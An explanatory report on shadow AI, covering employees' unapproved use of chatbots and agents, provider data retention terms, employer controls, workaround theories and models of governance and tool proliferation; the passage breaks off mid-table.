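# Shadow AI: employees' use of AI tools outside company controls

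## What shadow AI is and how companies try to prevent it

Shadow AI is the use of AI at work that the employer has not approved. In a typical case, an employee rushing to finish a report pastes a confidential contract into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary of the termination clauses. Nobody else at the company knows that the employee has shared the contract with an outside service. Such use is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a global study from 2025 in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

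Definitions differ over whether the employer has to be unaware. *Shadow IT*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines the older and wider category of shadow IT as "unknown assets" that people use for business purposes. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) instead defines shadow AI by lack of approval, as unsanctioned use outside the organization's controls. Approval is the better test for AI because managers often know about the use. One manager interviewed for the paper, at an Australian infrastructure operator, expected to block public chatbots only once staff had a corporate one. Use that a manager notices and tolerates is still shadow AI if nobody has approved it.

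### Four things that can lack approval

The most obvious form of shadow AI is a tool the company hasn't approved. For example, a recruiter might install a browser extension that drafts emails, though nobody in the IT department has heard of its maker.

Using an approved tool through a personal account can also be shadow AI. For example, a company may pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, but an employee who is already signed in to a personal account on the same website uses that instead. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) calls work done through personal accounts "bring your own AI" (BYOAI) and treats all of it as a form of shadow AI. That definition is slightly too broad, since some employers allow personal accounts. The same reasoning was used before chatbots. The NCSC's *Spotlight on shadow IT* counts sensitive company data in an employee's personal cloud storage as shadow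 IT.

The data can lack approval even when the tool and the account have it. A hospital permits an AI assistant for administrative letters, and a clerk uploads patient records. (Source code was the sensitive material at Samsung, which banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff had put some into a public chatbot.)

AI use can be unapproved because of its purpose, even when the tool and the data are allowed, and this is the easiest case to overlook. For example, a personnel manager might ask the company's approved assistant to rank job applications. The manager is entitled to read the applications, but the company hasn't approved using the assistant to rank candidates. One person interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues described staff combining approved technology with data they could properly access "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved".

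Shadow AI can also arise without employees looking for new tools, when a vendor adds an AI assistant to software the company has already approved. Google, for example, turns its Gemini app on by default for organizations that use its Workspace suite, and an administrator who does not want it has to switch it off. Because the software is approved, an employee who uses the new feature may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it. If nobody has, the use is unapproved, though it would be odd to blame the employee.

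### From shadow IT to shadow AI

Shadow IT is any hardware, software or online service that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis attribute it to business units needing tools faster than central IT can supply them, and to cloud services and personal devices making tools very easy to get. These staff rarely mean harm. All of this also applies to the use of AI tools without approval.

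One difference is that shadow AI takes less effort from an employee. Older shadow IT often left evidence, such as an installed program, an invoice or a server under a desk. A chatbot needs only a browser tab and a free account, so there may be no installation to record in the company's inventory and no purchase for the finance department to query.

The other difference is what happens to the data. Pasting a document into an AI tool puts all of it on another company's servers, as does uploading it to a personal storage account. But a storage service mostly holds the file, whereas AI systems transform, store and reuse what they receive, as Bello and Hastings point out, and some of that reuse is impossible to undo.

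### What happens to a pasted document

When the employee submits the contract, the browser encrypts the text and sends it to OpenAI, whose model processes it and returns the summary. OpenAI stores content from personal accounts on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat remains in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it or has already unlinked it from the account. If the employee uploaded the contract as a file, ChatGPT may have saved it separately, in which case deleting the chat does not delete the file.

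A limited number of authorized OpenAI staff and contractors can open user content to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

On personal ChatGPT plans, including paid ones, permission to train on chats is on by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can switch it off, but the change applies only to new conversations, so it doesn't cover a contract pasted earlier. The terms permit training but don't specify whether a given contract will ever enter a training set, or whether a model would afterwards reproduce any of it.

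Other providers set different terms. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Since 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has required users of personal accounts to choose whether it may train on their chats, a change announced in its *Updates to our consumer terms*. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user agrees, the company may keep the chats in de-identified form for up to five years. If the user later withdraws consent or deletes a chat, it is kept out of future training, but its use in models already trained and in training runs under way cannot be undone.

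The business versions of the same products come with different contracts.

| Provider | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Training on by default; the user can opt out for new chats | No training by default; on Enterprise plans the employer sets how long data stays |
| Google (Gemini) | Use for improving AI, with some human review, while the "Keep activity" setting is on; automatic deletion after 18 months unless the user changes it | No training or human review without permission; the employer chooses deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months |
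| Anthropic (Claude) | Training if the user allows it, with retention of up to five years | No training unless the employer joins a partner program; the employer can export staff conversations |

So the same contract, pasted into the same model, can fall under quite different terms depending on which login the employee used. With a business login, Anthropic treats the employer as the "controller" of the data, the party that decides how the provider may use it, and lets the employer read what staff have typed. This protects the company, but it may also lead some employees to prefer their own accounts.

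Neither kind of contract guarantees that data is deleted on schedule. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its usage policy, and this exception also applies to business customers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* In 2025, during a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve even the chats that users had deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans and also Team, a plan sold to businesses, but not Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The duty to keep new data ended that September, though OpenAI retained some of what it had stored since April.

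### The controls, and what each one reveals

A written policy is the cheapest control, but by itself it gives the employer no information about what staff do. The strictest kind bans a tool without any technical means of enforcing the ban. It works to the extent that employees know the rule and choose to follow it.

In an approval review, an employee asks to use a tool for a particular task, and people from security, legal and purchasing check the provider's terms, where the data will be stored and who will be able to log in. The employer learns only about the tools that employees submit. Review also takes time, which employees consider when they compare the approved route with using a tool without permission. The approved route for a task therefore includes the wait for permission as well as the permitted tools and procedures.

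A technical block stops company devices or networks from reaching a tool. Usually a web gateway or a cloud access security broker, software that sits between staff and online services, checks each destination against a list. The list has to be long and current. Microsoft's version of this software has more than 31,000 applications in its catalog and, Canale and Soulis note, cannot discover one that is missing from it. The NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, accepts that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Employees may also respond to a block by moving their unapproved use to personal devices or accounts that the employer cannot observe. This is called displacement, and in the company's own records it looks the same as if they had stopped using the tool.

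Data loss prevention (DLP) software examines the content leaving a laptop, mail system or web gateway, rather than where it is going. It can warn the employee, demand a justification, log the event or stop the transfer. DLP could catch the pasted contract if it carries a "confidential" label or contains a recognizable pattern, such as account numbers. An unlabeled strategy memo is harder to detect. The software also misses photographs of the screen, which one of the Australian interviewees mentioned as an easy workaround, because they never pass through it.

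A company login ties the AI account to the employee's work identity. OpenAI offers this on its business plans through single sign-on, which lets the employer decide who can log in and which features they can use. Bello and Hastings note that identity controls do not directly govern personal AI accounts. The controls can still limit each person's access to internal files, which leaves less for anyone to copy out.

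Finally, companies can log the use of their own accounts. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes logs of sign-ins and administrators' actions that Enterprise customers can export, and Google and Anthropic have equivalents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a retention period of six years for the activity record. These logs are the fullest view an employer gets, but they cover only people who use the approved accounts, so they contain nothing about the employee who used a personal account for the contract.

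### Agents and OAuth grants

The discussion so far assumes a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the employee to act on it, but an AI agent takes actions itself. By Canale and Soulis's definition, an agent connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, a browser or access to files. The result of each action goes back to the model, whose output determines the next one.

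An employee using a chatbot chooses which document leaves the company. An agent told to "get the contract summary ready for the client" may search the shared drive, open a dozen files, send parts of them to the model and email the result. It does this with the employee's permissions, so the company's systems record the employee opening files they are allowed to open.

Agents can also be hard to find. Canale and Soulis examined a Windows workstation on which Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, had left every kind of trace they looked for, including an installed package, configuration folders and a history of past projects. A short custom Python script that behaved similarly left two traces, a connection to the model provider and a command shell. Ordinary developer tools also open connections and run shells, so this behavior alone is not enough to identify the script as an agent. An agent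 that runs a model on the laptop does not need the outside connection.

Many agents and chatbots also ask to connect to the user's mail, calendar or files, usually through an OAuth grant, a permission that lets one online service act on a user's account at another without the password. When the employee clicks "Allow", the AI service receives a digital key to whatever the consent screen listed, perhaps all the mail in the account, and can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Data then moves from one cloud service to the other without passing through the employee's laptop, where a block or DLP software might have caught it. Some providers limit how they use this data. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on raw content from connected services, though it may train on text that someone copies from them into the chat. OpenAI's *How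 to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* states that disconnecting an app ends future access but leaves in place the conversations that already drew on the app's data.

### The claim under test

Most advice on shadow AI rests on the claim that policies meant to contain AI use fail when the approved route is slower or worse than the unapproved one. The NCSC first made this argument about shadow IT. In guidance reported by DIGIT, an NCSC researcher wrote that when staff resort to insecure workarounds, this suggests that "existing policies need refining". In 2026 the agency extended the argument to AI. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that employees turn to unauthorized tools because the approved ones do not meet their needs or because the rules are unclear or too strict, so simply banning the tools is unlikely to work. Bello and Hastings add that banning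 tools without offering a usable alternative tends to lead employees who were experimenting openly to hide their use. The remedy that follows is to give staff an approved tool for the same task.

These judgments come from experience, but they combine several claims, some of which could be true without the others. A slow approved route may push people toward their own accounts without being the main reason they use them, since someone who has never read the policy isn't comparing the two. A block might move some use onto phones and still reduce the total. A good approved tool might change little if it arrives after employees have got used to their own accounts.

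The evidence varies in quality. Theories of rule-breaking at work suggest why employees might use unapproved AI, and the results of formal models depend on the assumptions chosen. Case reports show what happened in particular companies, usually ones where something went wrong. Managers in interviews can describe motives and trade-offs, but they see only part of what their staff do. Surveys reach many more people but rely on them to admit breaking rules. Monitoring data avoid that problem, though they miss AI use on personal phones. Comparisons between workplaces that banned, approved or encouraged AI come closest to a direct test of these policies, provided the workplaces were otherwise alike.

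## Why employees bypass a slower approved route

People worked around slow official systems long before chatbots existed. Nurses bypassed medication software, call-center staff typed in dummy data to reach the next screen, and office workers borrowed a colleague's login because their own took months to arrive. Researchers who have built theories from such cases agree that a slow approved route gives people a reason to bypass it, but they disagree about how much of the behavior this explains and what happens once bypassing it becomes routine.

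### Obstacles and workarounds

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), the most general account, defines a workaround as a change that people make to an existing way of working because something seems to stop them from reaching their own goal or the organization's. The obstacle can be a broken machine, missing information or a management rule, and it only has to look like an obstacle to the person doing the work.

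A worker who meets such an obstacle thinks of ways round it, weighs their perceived benefits, drawbacks and risks, and then picks one or drops the idea. Monitoring affects this choice because it changes the chance that somebody will notice, and the worker's ethics may affect it too. The worker also has to know how to carry out the workaround, which is seldom difficult with a chatbot. The consequences can reach people who had no part in the decision. The employee with the confidential contract, for example, faces a long document and a close deadline and gets round them by using a personal ChatGPT account, which puts some of the risk on the other party to the contract.

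Of the cases Alter collected, one from an international hotel chain is probably the closest to shadow AI. The chain limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked common social networks on its internal network, though sales and marketing staff needed larger attachments and social networks to reach customers. Staff quietly used mobile devices to connect to the much faster guest network. One marketing manager personally paid for a private connection from home, with the tacit support of an immediate boss and the hotel's general manager.

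Removing the obstacle that employees bypass isn't always the right response, because sometimes it is there for a good reason. In five nursing homes, the software for ordering medication blocked excessive doses. Staff who ran into the block mostly entered several orders for the same drug until they reached the full amount, instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or physician. A security review of an AI tool is slow partly because somebody is reading the provider's terms, and a company that skips this step to save time gets a faster approved route that protects less.

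Alter's theory is hard to use as evidence about slow routes because it covers not only delay but also broken technology, conflicting goals and cheating, such as doctors changing a diagnosis code to get paid more. Alter also fitted the theory to published examples and found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered but never attempted. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often people work around a slow procedure and how often they put up with it. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) add that studies have sometimes used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, which casts doubt on some of the theoretical conclusions.

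### How much effort people will spend on security

Employees usually have more than one security rule to follow. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The answers depended on the burdens and benefits of compliance for the employee, and on those the employee thought it had for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, then comply less. The effort they will make before reaching that point is their compliance budget, and a company should use it where it matters most.

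In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, Sasse explains that the burden accumulates over tasks and that the burden employees perceive matters more than what an observer could measure. It includes mental effort, delay, and having to restart an interrupted task. Sasse gives examples of people spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Someone in that position may have no patience left for even a five-minute form requesting an AI tool. The same form might cause no trouble at a company with fewer passwords.

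Employees may bypass a slower approved route for reasons other than laziness. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) recounts security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that users who reject security advice can be economically rational, because following the advice takes time every day, while the harm it guards against may never reach them.

The main weakness of the compliance budget is that it is hard to measure. Seventeen interviews can show that people think about effort, but not when they stop tolerating it. The theory could also become circular, because if the only sign of an exhausted budget is that somebody broke a rule, it can explain any violation. A fair test would first measure each employee's security burden and then check whether those with the heaviest burden broke more rules.

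### Rule-breakers who care about security

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 described active steps to protect it, yet many of the same people broke the company's rules. Security departments, by contrast, often assume that employees break rules because they don't understand or don't care about them.

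Time was a common reason for bypassing the rules. Forty-seven interviewees said that following the rules slowed their work at times, and 38 said that slow IT support or slow access setup sometimes forced them to find their own solution. Thirteen mentioned using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. One new team member waited about four months for access, using other people's logins in the meantime, and left the team shortly after getting it. Nineteen interviewees said they behaved securely because the secure way fitted into their work or took almost no effort.

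Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the protective measures that employees invent when they think they cannot follow the official ones. For example, an employee without an encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. An employee using a chatbot might similarly remove the client's name from a contract before pasting it. This gives some protection, but the employee may overestimate it, since the prices, dates and project details can still identify the client.

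Among the older studies, these interviews are the best evidence that slow procedures cause rule-breaking, but the interviewees were all volunteers from one company who responded to a newsletter. The counts show how many people mentioned a problem, not how often it occurred. People explaining why they broke a rule also have a reason to blame a slow system rather than give a less flattering explanation, and employees who don't know about a rule can't report breaking it. *Comply or die is dead*, based on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees, also identifies the conflict between security and productive work as the key driver of non-compliance. It comes from the same research group at University College London, so it is not independent confirmation.

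### The decision in numbers

In the 2014 case study *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes*, employees weighed risks against benefits before using a workaround. An invented example shows how the speed of the approved route can affect such a decision.

Suppose a task takes 4 hours by hand and 1 hour with an unapproved AI tool, and the worker values an hour at $50. If the employer finds out, the worker loses $5,000, perhaps through a missed bonus. The chance of this is 1% each time. The worker compares two amounts:

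- the value of the time saved, which is the hours saved multiplied by $50;
- the expected cost of detection, which is 1% of $5,000, or $50.

At first, the only approved route is to work by hand. An unapproved tool would save the worker 3 hours, worth $150, at an expected cost of $50, so the worker uses it.

Now the employer provides an approved tool that does the task in 1.5 hours. Using the unapproved tool instead saves only half an hour, worth $25. This is less than the $50 expected cost, so the worker complies. If the approved tool takes 2.5 hours, bypassing it saves $75 and the worker keeps using the unapproved tool. In this example, the worker complies if the approved tool takes less than 2 hours, which is within an hour of the unapproved one.

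Paperwork can account for part of the 2.5 hours. A tool that does the task in 1.5 hours isn't worth using if each use also requires an hour of paperwork. If the worker fills in the form once and then uses the tool for 20 tasks, the paperwork adds only three minutes to each, and complying is worthwhile again. The effect of waiting is harder to estimate. A worker who can do other things during a two-week review loses little, unless the task is due before the review ends.

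The employer could instead have employees keep doing the work manually and raise the expected cost of detection. For that cost to outweigh $150, either the chance of detection would have to exceed 3% or the penalty would have to exceed $15,000.

This calculation leaves out possible harm to the company or its clients, although the employees interviewed by Beautement and colleagues did consider the company's costs and benefits. A worker who would give up more than $100 worth of time to avoid exposing a client's data would do the task by hand even if there were no approved tool. The calculation also values each hour saved at $50, but a salaried worker doesn't receive that money. The gain might be an evening at home or praise for finishing early, and it may be small if managers respond to fast work by assigning more of it.

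### How the exception becomes normal

The chance of detection was fixed in that example, but people revise their estimates as they gain experience. The best-known account of how a group gets used to risk is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance". The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in these joints on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analyzed the damage, judged the remaining margin sufficient and let the shuttle fly again. They then treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

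People now often use Vaughan's phrase more loosely, for staff who ignore rules. NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, but they came to consider more damage normal. They could also examine the seals after a flight. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot gets a summary back but doesn't learn who else has seen the text, so the absence of visible harm is even weaker evidence of safety.

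The worker in the example can learn in the same way. Suppose the worker now starts by guessing that the chance of detection is 1 in 10, and lowers the estimate to 1 in (10 + *n*) after *n* harmless uses. This is a standard form of Bayesian updating, equivalent to assuming that the employer caught one of ten earlier uses and adding each new use to the total. The expected cost starts at $500, far more than the $150 saved. After 24 harmless uses, the estimate is 1 in 34 and the expected cost is about $147, so using the unapproved tool seems worthwhile.

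A faster approved tool delays that point considerably:

| Approved route | Value of time saved by bypassing it | Choice if the risk stays at 1% | Harmless uses before bypassing seems worthwhile, starting from 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 4 hours | $150 | Bypass | 24 |
| Approved tool, 2.5 hours | $75 | Bypass | 57 |
| Approved tool, 1.5 hours | $25 | Comply | 191 |

Whether the worker switches also depends on when the approved tool arrives. If the 1.5-hour tool arrives after 100 harmless uses, the worker puts the expected cost at about $45 and switches to the approved tool. After 200 harmless uses, the worker puts it at about $24 and doesn't switch.

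This explanation doesn't account for the first 24 uses, because a worker who expects to lose $500 shouldn't use the tool even once. The worker may face a deadline so important that saving three hours is worth more than $500, or may not yet know the rule. The worker may also learn from other people's experience. If eight colleagues have each used the tool three times without trouble, that makes 24 harmless uses before the worker has tried it. One employee interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues described being taught to get blocked files past the company's filter by having the sender change the file extension.

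The worker's reasoning is sensible. If the true chance of detection is 1% per use, about 79% of workers would get through 24 uses without the employer noticing, and an estimate of 1 in 34 is closer to the truth than the original 1 in 10. The mistake is to assume that nothing has gone wrong because nobody has noticed. A leak may come to light months later, or never be traced to the person responsible.

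In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained a similar drift without assuming that anyone changes their beliefs. He pictured work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe work. Managers seeking efficiency push work away from economic failure, and staff seeking an easier day push it away from overload. Both pressures move it toward the safety limit. People often can't see where that limit lies, because one person's shortcut has no visible effect as long as someone else's precaution still works. For example, a junior lawyer might trust an AI summary because a partner will check it, while the partner checks it with the same chatbot.

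Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts lead to different remedies. If harmless experience has made people overconfident, news of a leak should make them more careful. But under constant pressure for efficiency, the effect of such news will fade, and Rasmussen thought safety campaigns worked only while somebody kept them up. He preferred to make the limit visible and help people learn to work near it. For AI use, a warning that appears when somebody pastes client data would do more to achieve this than an annual training course.

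### Discoveries that employees keep to themselves

In 2024 Julian Waters-Lynch, Darcy Allen, Jason Potts and Chris Berg proposed a theory of "shadow user innovation", in which hidden AI use is a source of useful discoveries as well as a risk. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't come with a list of the tasks it can do in a claims department, and the people who handle claims are best placed to find out. If they have to experiment in secret, the company takes on the risk without learning what they found.

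Silic, Silic and Oblakovic raised a similar idea in 2016, when they asked whether shadow IT could be a source of user innovation. Canale and Soulis cite research that treats such innovation as something to channel rather than suppress. They also describe a study of 27 shadow systems that organizations discovered and then phased out, replaced or continued under official management. NTU Singapore's *The rise of ‘shadow productivity’ in the age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, with examples such as a recruiter who summarizes resumes in minutes. Professionals often get these benefits through personal accounts, in ways their companies can't track or scale.

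The worker in the worked example has several reasons to keep quiet. Telling the employer might end the use of the tool, and with it a saving of $150 per task, or bring the $5,000 penalty or more work. Even a perfectly fast approved tool doesn't entirely remove this problem, because a worker who finishes in one hour and lets the boss assume it took four may not want a company account that records the actual time.

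The theory may overrate hidden use, since people who find something useful are more likely to talk about it than people whose experiments fail. A discovery can also save time without being safe. The recruiter's summaries may be quick but leave out a good candidate's main qualification, and if the recruiter is using AI secretly, nobody else will check them.

### Explanations that do not depend on speed

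Some employees don't know the rule. Kirlappos and colleagues list lack of awareness as one of three causes of non-compliance, along with rules that take too much effort to follow and rules that are impossible to follow. Sixty-two of their interviewees said the company did not communicate adequately about security. Training may not help much if people skip through it. In a study that Alter cites, many workers got through a mandatory course by repeatedly pressing the return key.

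Others know there is a policy but can't tell what it covers. If the rule is "do not enter confidential information", an employee may reasonably wonder whether a draft agenda counts. The Conversation's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025) suggests that clearer rules could reduce shadow AI. Unclear rules can also make the approved route slower, since a cautious employee has to ask and wait for an answer.

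Employees may also bypass the approved route out of habit. Someone who uses a personal chatbot every evening may open the same tab at work without thinking. Alter describes a factory where engineers installed a temporary manual workaround for a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it, even though it was inefficient, and prevented the engineers from removing it.

Managers may encourage the bypass, or at least allow it. According to Kirlappos and colleagues, line managers went along with shadow security because they too valued productivity over security. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a case study of two organizations, examines situations in which managers can either prohibit a workaround or tolerate it to improve performance. Even silent tolerance changes the worker's calculation. If a tolerant manager cuts the chance of a penalty from 1% to 0.2%, the expected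 cost falls to $10, and the worker no longer prefers the 1.5-hour approved tool. The wider culture may have a similar effect. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, reports that employees comply less when they think their organization doesn't take security seriously. It also reports that burdensome rules lead to deliberate violations, so both explanations can apply to the same workplace.

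Finally, employees may fear that others will judge them for using AI. Workers quoted in an Australian report, described in The Conversation, said that using AI felt like cheating or that they were afraid of seeming lazy. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* supports this explanation with experiments in which requiring applicants to disclose AI use led some to hide it. This fear mainly explains why people hide their AI use, which they could also do with an approved tool. It leads to unapproved use when a manager can read the records of the approved account but not those of a personal one.

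### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different response to the same change at work.

1. If slowness is the main cause, unapproved use should fall when the approved route gets faster, even if the rules and training stay the same. It should rise again if the route slows down. The same employee should comply on tasks that the approved tool does well and bypass it on those it does badly.
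2. Where ignorance is the cause, telling people the rule should reduce unapproved use quickly, without a new tool. A faster tool that nobody announces should change little.
3. Unclear rules should produce most violations in borderline cases. Clarifying them should also increase approved use, because some employees will discover that what they were avoiding is allowed.
4. Habit should make long-standing users of personal accounts keep them after a better approved tool arrives. Employees who join later, and have no such habit at work, should choose the approved one.
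5. If managers' encouragement matters most, unapproved use should differ between teams that have the same rules, tools and kinds of work. It should change when a team gets a new manager.
6. Fear of judgment should keep people on personal accounts even when the approved tool is equally fast, especially if managers can see who uses it. Making those records private should help more than making the tool faster.
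7. If the compliance budget is real, the same AI approval procedure should cause more violations where employees already carry a heavier burden of other security tasks.
8. Shadow user innovation implies that employees will reveal more of their methods if the company promises not to punish them and lets them keep part of the time they save. Speeding up the approved tool would not be enough.

Most policy changes test several of these predictions at once. When a company introduces an approved chatbot, it usually announces the tool, reminds staff of the rules and shows that managers now favor AI. If unapproved use then falls, the reason may be speed or any of these other changes. Comparing tasks is more informative. Suppose the new chatbot handles contracts well and spreadsheets badly. If staff stop using personal accounts for contracts but keep using them for spreadsheets, the most likely explanation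 is the quality of the approved route, since everyone received the same announcement and reminder.

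## Mathematical models of bans and unapproved AI agents

Two models from 2026 describe whole companies rather than one employee's choices. Bello and Hastings score how much AI risk a company leaves uncontrolled at each of five levels of governance, and conclude that a ban leaves nearly all of it uncontrolled. Canale and Soulis calculate how many unapproved tools build up once AI agents can write tools themselves. Neither pair fitted their model to data about employees.

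### Five levels of governance

Companies can follow published frameworks for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These frameworks are written for AI systems that the company runs. If an employee uses a personal account, the company can't inspect the model or its logs, so it can't apply much of the advice. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of a framework's coverage can still be enforced. Their figures imply that the frameworks cover about 92% of the risks on paper, so a company can enforce coverage of 23%. They call the remaining 77% the Framework Gap Index (FGI) and write it as 0.77.

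Technical controls then narrow the gap. The model has seven families of them. Four are web gateways, cloud access security brokers, DLP software and identity controls. The other three are software that finds where sensitive data is stored, software that checks the settings of online applications, and software that trims excessive permissions in cloud systems. The formula is:

FGI = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of the seven families in use)

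The 0.90 comes from the assumption that a company using all seven closes 90% of the gap. At level 3, for example, a company uses three of the seven, which gives 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 3/7) = 0.47.

| Level | Rules and training | Control families added | Share in use | FGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | Written ban | None | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | Informal guidance | Finding sensitive data (limited scanning) | 1/7 | 0.67 |
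| 3. Guardrails | Approved workflows and tools, training by role | DLP, web gateway | 3/7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Named people accountable, human checks on AI output | Cloud access security broker, application settings, identity | 6/7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | All measures combined, a culture of reporting problems | Cloud permissions | 1 | 0.08 |

The gap falls fastest on reaching levels 3 and 4, which add the most families of controls. In the formula, each family lowers the gap by about 0.10, whichever one it is. Level 3 adds two families and level 4 adds three, while each of the other steps adds one. This is a simpler explanation than Bello and Hastings's, which links the faster fall to the kinds of control added at those levels.

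### Why the ban scores badly

Level 1 is a written ban with no technical controls. The share of families in use is zero, so the formula returns its starting value of 0.77, which Bello and Hastings define as the gap at level 1. The finding that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline therefore compares the ban with itself. A company with no AI policy would also score 0.77. That would be correct if no employee obeyed a written rule, but nobody tested this assumption.

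None of the five levels is an enforced ban either, but the formula can still score such a ban. A company that forbids chatbots and blocks them with a web gateway has one family in use, which gives a gap of 0.67. If it adds a cloud access security broker and DLP, the gap falls to 0.47, the same as for a level 3 company that gives its staff an approved tool and trains them to use it.

The two companies get the same score because approved tools and training have no numerical weight. Bello and Hastings left them out because guessing their effects would "manufacture unsupported precision". This is a sensible reason, but it means the calculation can't show whether a slow approved route makes a policy fail. The calculation also ignores displacement, so a block that moved every employee onto a personal phone would still count as an improvement.

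Bello and Hastings base their argument about hidden AI use on earlier research and case reports, and their equations don't include it. Later citations can obscure this. Canale and Soulis, for instance, quote the argument as a finding to support their statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

### A sensitivity test that could not fail

Bello and Hastings also combine their results into a governance score from 1 to 5. Modeled reductions in data leakage, detection time and the number of exposed points make up 40% of the score, the part of the frameworks that the company can enforce makes up 30%, and the share of control families in use makes up the other 30%. The score rises from 1.3 at level 1 to 4.3 at level 5. Of that 3-point increase, 1.2 points come from having the controls in place, regardless of their effect.

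To check how much the results depended on their choices, Bello and Hastings varied the share of framework coverage that survives on personal accounts from 15% to 40%, and also varied the weights in the overall score. The gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 at level 1 and from 0.06 to 0.09 at level 5. Higher levels always did better, but they acknowledge that the structure of the model guarantees this. Changing the surviving share changes the starting value, and the gap at level 5 is always a tenth of that value.

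The assumed value of 0.90, which was kept fixed, matters more. If all seven families together closed only 30% of the gap, level 5 would score 0.54, worse than level 3 does now.

The paper acknowledges most of its other weaknesses. Its authors chose the parameters themselves, using published figures where they found any, and ran the model without probability distributions. Their account of the risks rests on 24 studies from a hand-assembled collection, which a single researcher coded. They describe the results as meaningful in direction and relative size, but not as absolute measurements. Even the relative sizes seem doubtful to the extent that they depend on treating seven very different controls as equally useful.

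### How unapproved tools build up

Canale and Soulis model a stock, the number of unapproved tools in a company at a given time. They begin with ordinary shadow IT, where people adopt tools that somebody else made. Each month a share δ of the tools disappears, either because the company finds and removes them or because staff stop using them. Each of the *A* employees who adopt such tools adds κ new ones. The stock *S* in the next month is what remains plus what arrives:

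*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*S*ₜ + κ*A*ₜ

Once all *N* employees are adopters, the stock *S* of unapproved tools settles at κ*N*/δ, the level at which removals (δ*S*) equal arrivals (κ*N*). If each employee adds one tool every 20 months (κ = 0.05) and 5% of tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), the company ends up with one unapproved tool per employee.

Agents change this in two ways. First, making a tool takes almost no effort, so an employee who has never written a program can ask an agent for a script that copies invoices into a spreadsheet. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Canale and Soulis cite, nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents. The evidence on speed is more mixed, and one randomized trial found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower on code they knew well. That trial is little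 guide to shadow IT, which depends more on how easily an amateur can get a small tool that is good enough. Canale and Soulis write ρ for the number of tools each user of an unapproved agent creates per month, and assume it is much larger than κ.

The other change is that some of these tools are agents too and can create more tools without a person asking. If a share φ of the stock consists of agents, and each makes σ new tools a month, the stock *X* produces σφ*X* new tools by itself. The equation becomes:

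*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Both δ and σφ multiply the existing stock, so the outcome depends on which is larger. If δ is larger, the company retires tools faster than they reproduce, and the stock settles at ρ*N*/(δ − σφ). If σφ is larger, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees there are. If the two are equal, the stock grows by the same number of tools every month.

Suppose one tool in five is an agent and each agent makes a new tool every two months. The reproduction term σφ is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Suppose also that everyone uses an unapproved agent from the first month and makes 0.5 tools a month with it. (Canale and Soulis have people adopt agents gradually, which delays the growth but doesn't change where it leads.) Starting with no tools, the number per employee would be:

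| Tools retired each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 22 | 177 | Exponential growth |
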